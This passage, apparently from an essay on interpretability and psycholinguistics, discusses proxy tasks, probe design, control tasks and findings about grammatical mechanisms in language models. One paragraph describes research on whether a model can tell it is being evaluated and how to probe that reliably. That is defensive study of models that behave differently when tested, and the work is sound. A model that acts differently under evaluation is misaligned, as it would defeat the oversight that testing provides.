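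Some interpretability researchers have also become less interested in complete explanations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a turn towards proxy tasks, which stand in for important safety problems and which researchers can test on today's models. The talk's first example is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

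*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this pragmatic approach from an ambitious one, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The survey also lists the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

Proxy tasks still need good experimental design. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test, using prompts from test suites and from ordinary users. The probe might detect only that test prompts are longer or more formal. Pairs of prompts that are identical except for one clue that the model is being tested would rule this out, and a control task would show how much the probe could memorise. An intervention could then show whether the information affects the model's behaviour.

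This is a good argument for borrowing the methods of psycholinguistics, but not its subject matter. A safety team can learn to build minimal pairs without studying filler-gap dependencies. Studying grammar would be more directly useful if the methods that work best on it also worked best on tasks such as detecting deception. Researchers could test whether they do by ranking the same methods on both.

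### What sharing has produced so far

Interpretability has gained the most, mainly through better checks on its methods. Control tasks, which were first used with linguistic probes, showed that much of DAS's apparent advantage over other methods could come from its flexibility. Tests on new words and constructions showed that some directions depended on a small vocabulary. These lessons about method also apply to interpretability research that has nothing to do with grammar.

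Sharing tools has also produced detailed findings about the models. Some of their grammatical information lies along single directions, they use the same attention heads for several filler-gap constructions, and a small model can keep both readings of an ambiguous sentence available. Researchers could not have established these results with sentence probabilities alone, or with interpretability methods but no controlled sentences. Benefits for the safety of deployed models are much harder to identify.

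The clearest example of a finding about a model that led to research on people is Lakretz and colleagues' work on the LSTM whose number units they had identified. The network relies on very few units to carry number over a distance, so it should have trouble when one long dependency sits inside another. In "The senators that the author near the pilots knows are good", for instance, it has to keep the number of "senators" while also matching "author" with "knows". In 2021, they confirmed that the network failed on inner dependencies of this kind, then tested people on similar sentences. People's errors followed much the same pattern, as expected from the network's mechanism. But people stayed above chance on the difficult inner dependencies, while the network fell below it, so people must have some way of keeping the two subjects apart that the network lacks.
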